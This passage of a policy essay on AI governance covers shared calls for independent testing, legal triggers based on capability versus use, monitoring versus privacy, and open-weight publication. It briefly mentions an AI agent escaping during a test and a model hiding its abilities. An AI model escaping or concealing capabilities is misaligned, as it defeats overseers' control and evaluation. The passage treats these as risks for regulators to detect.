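The camps agree more about remedies than about categories. Both want independent testing. The civil society attendees at Bletchley asked for it, and so did the coalition that wrote to the US Senate in September 2026. Official thinking about present harms had included such testing for some time. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included independent audits and protection from discrimination in its idea of safe systems. Many in both camps also want binding duties, because voluntary promises have lapsed too often.

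A law still has to specify what triggers a duty. A law that applies to models above a certain level of capability covers a developer whose AI agent escapes during a test, but not a welfare agency, whose software may be quite simple. One that applies to decisions about people's benefits, jobs or credit covers the welfare agency, but not an AI agent that nobody has deployed yet. A legislature can pass both kinds of rule, as the EU did in its AI Act, but it will then need two kinds of inspector, because someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities won't necessarily know how to audit a benefits office.

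Some conflicts can't be resolved with more money. To catch a criminal planning a cyberattack, a developer has to monitor what its users type, and closer monitoring leaves everyone else with less privacy. Officials who worked only from the 2026 headings could easily miss this loss of privacy, because privacy no longer has its own heading.

Open-weight models present a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues write that these models particularly help researchers and businesses with few resources, which matters to anyone worried about a handful of companies controlling AI. They also write that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. A minister deciding whether a developer may publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking can't satisfy both concerns. The case for refusing seems stronger there, because a government can allow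 publication later but can't reverse it. The concern about concentrated power should take priority when a model's worst likely use is writing spam.
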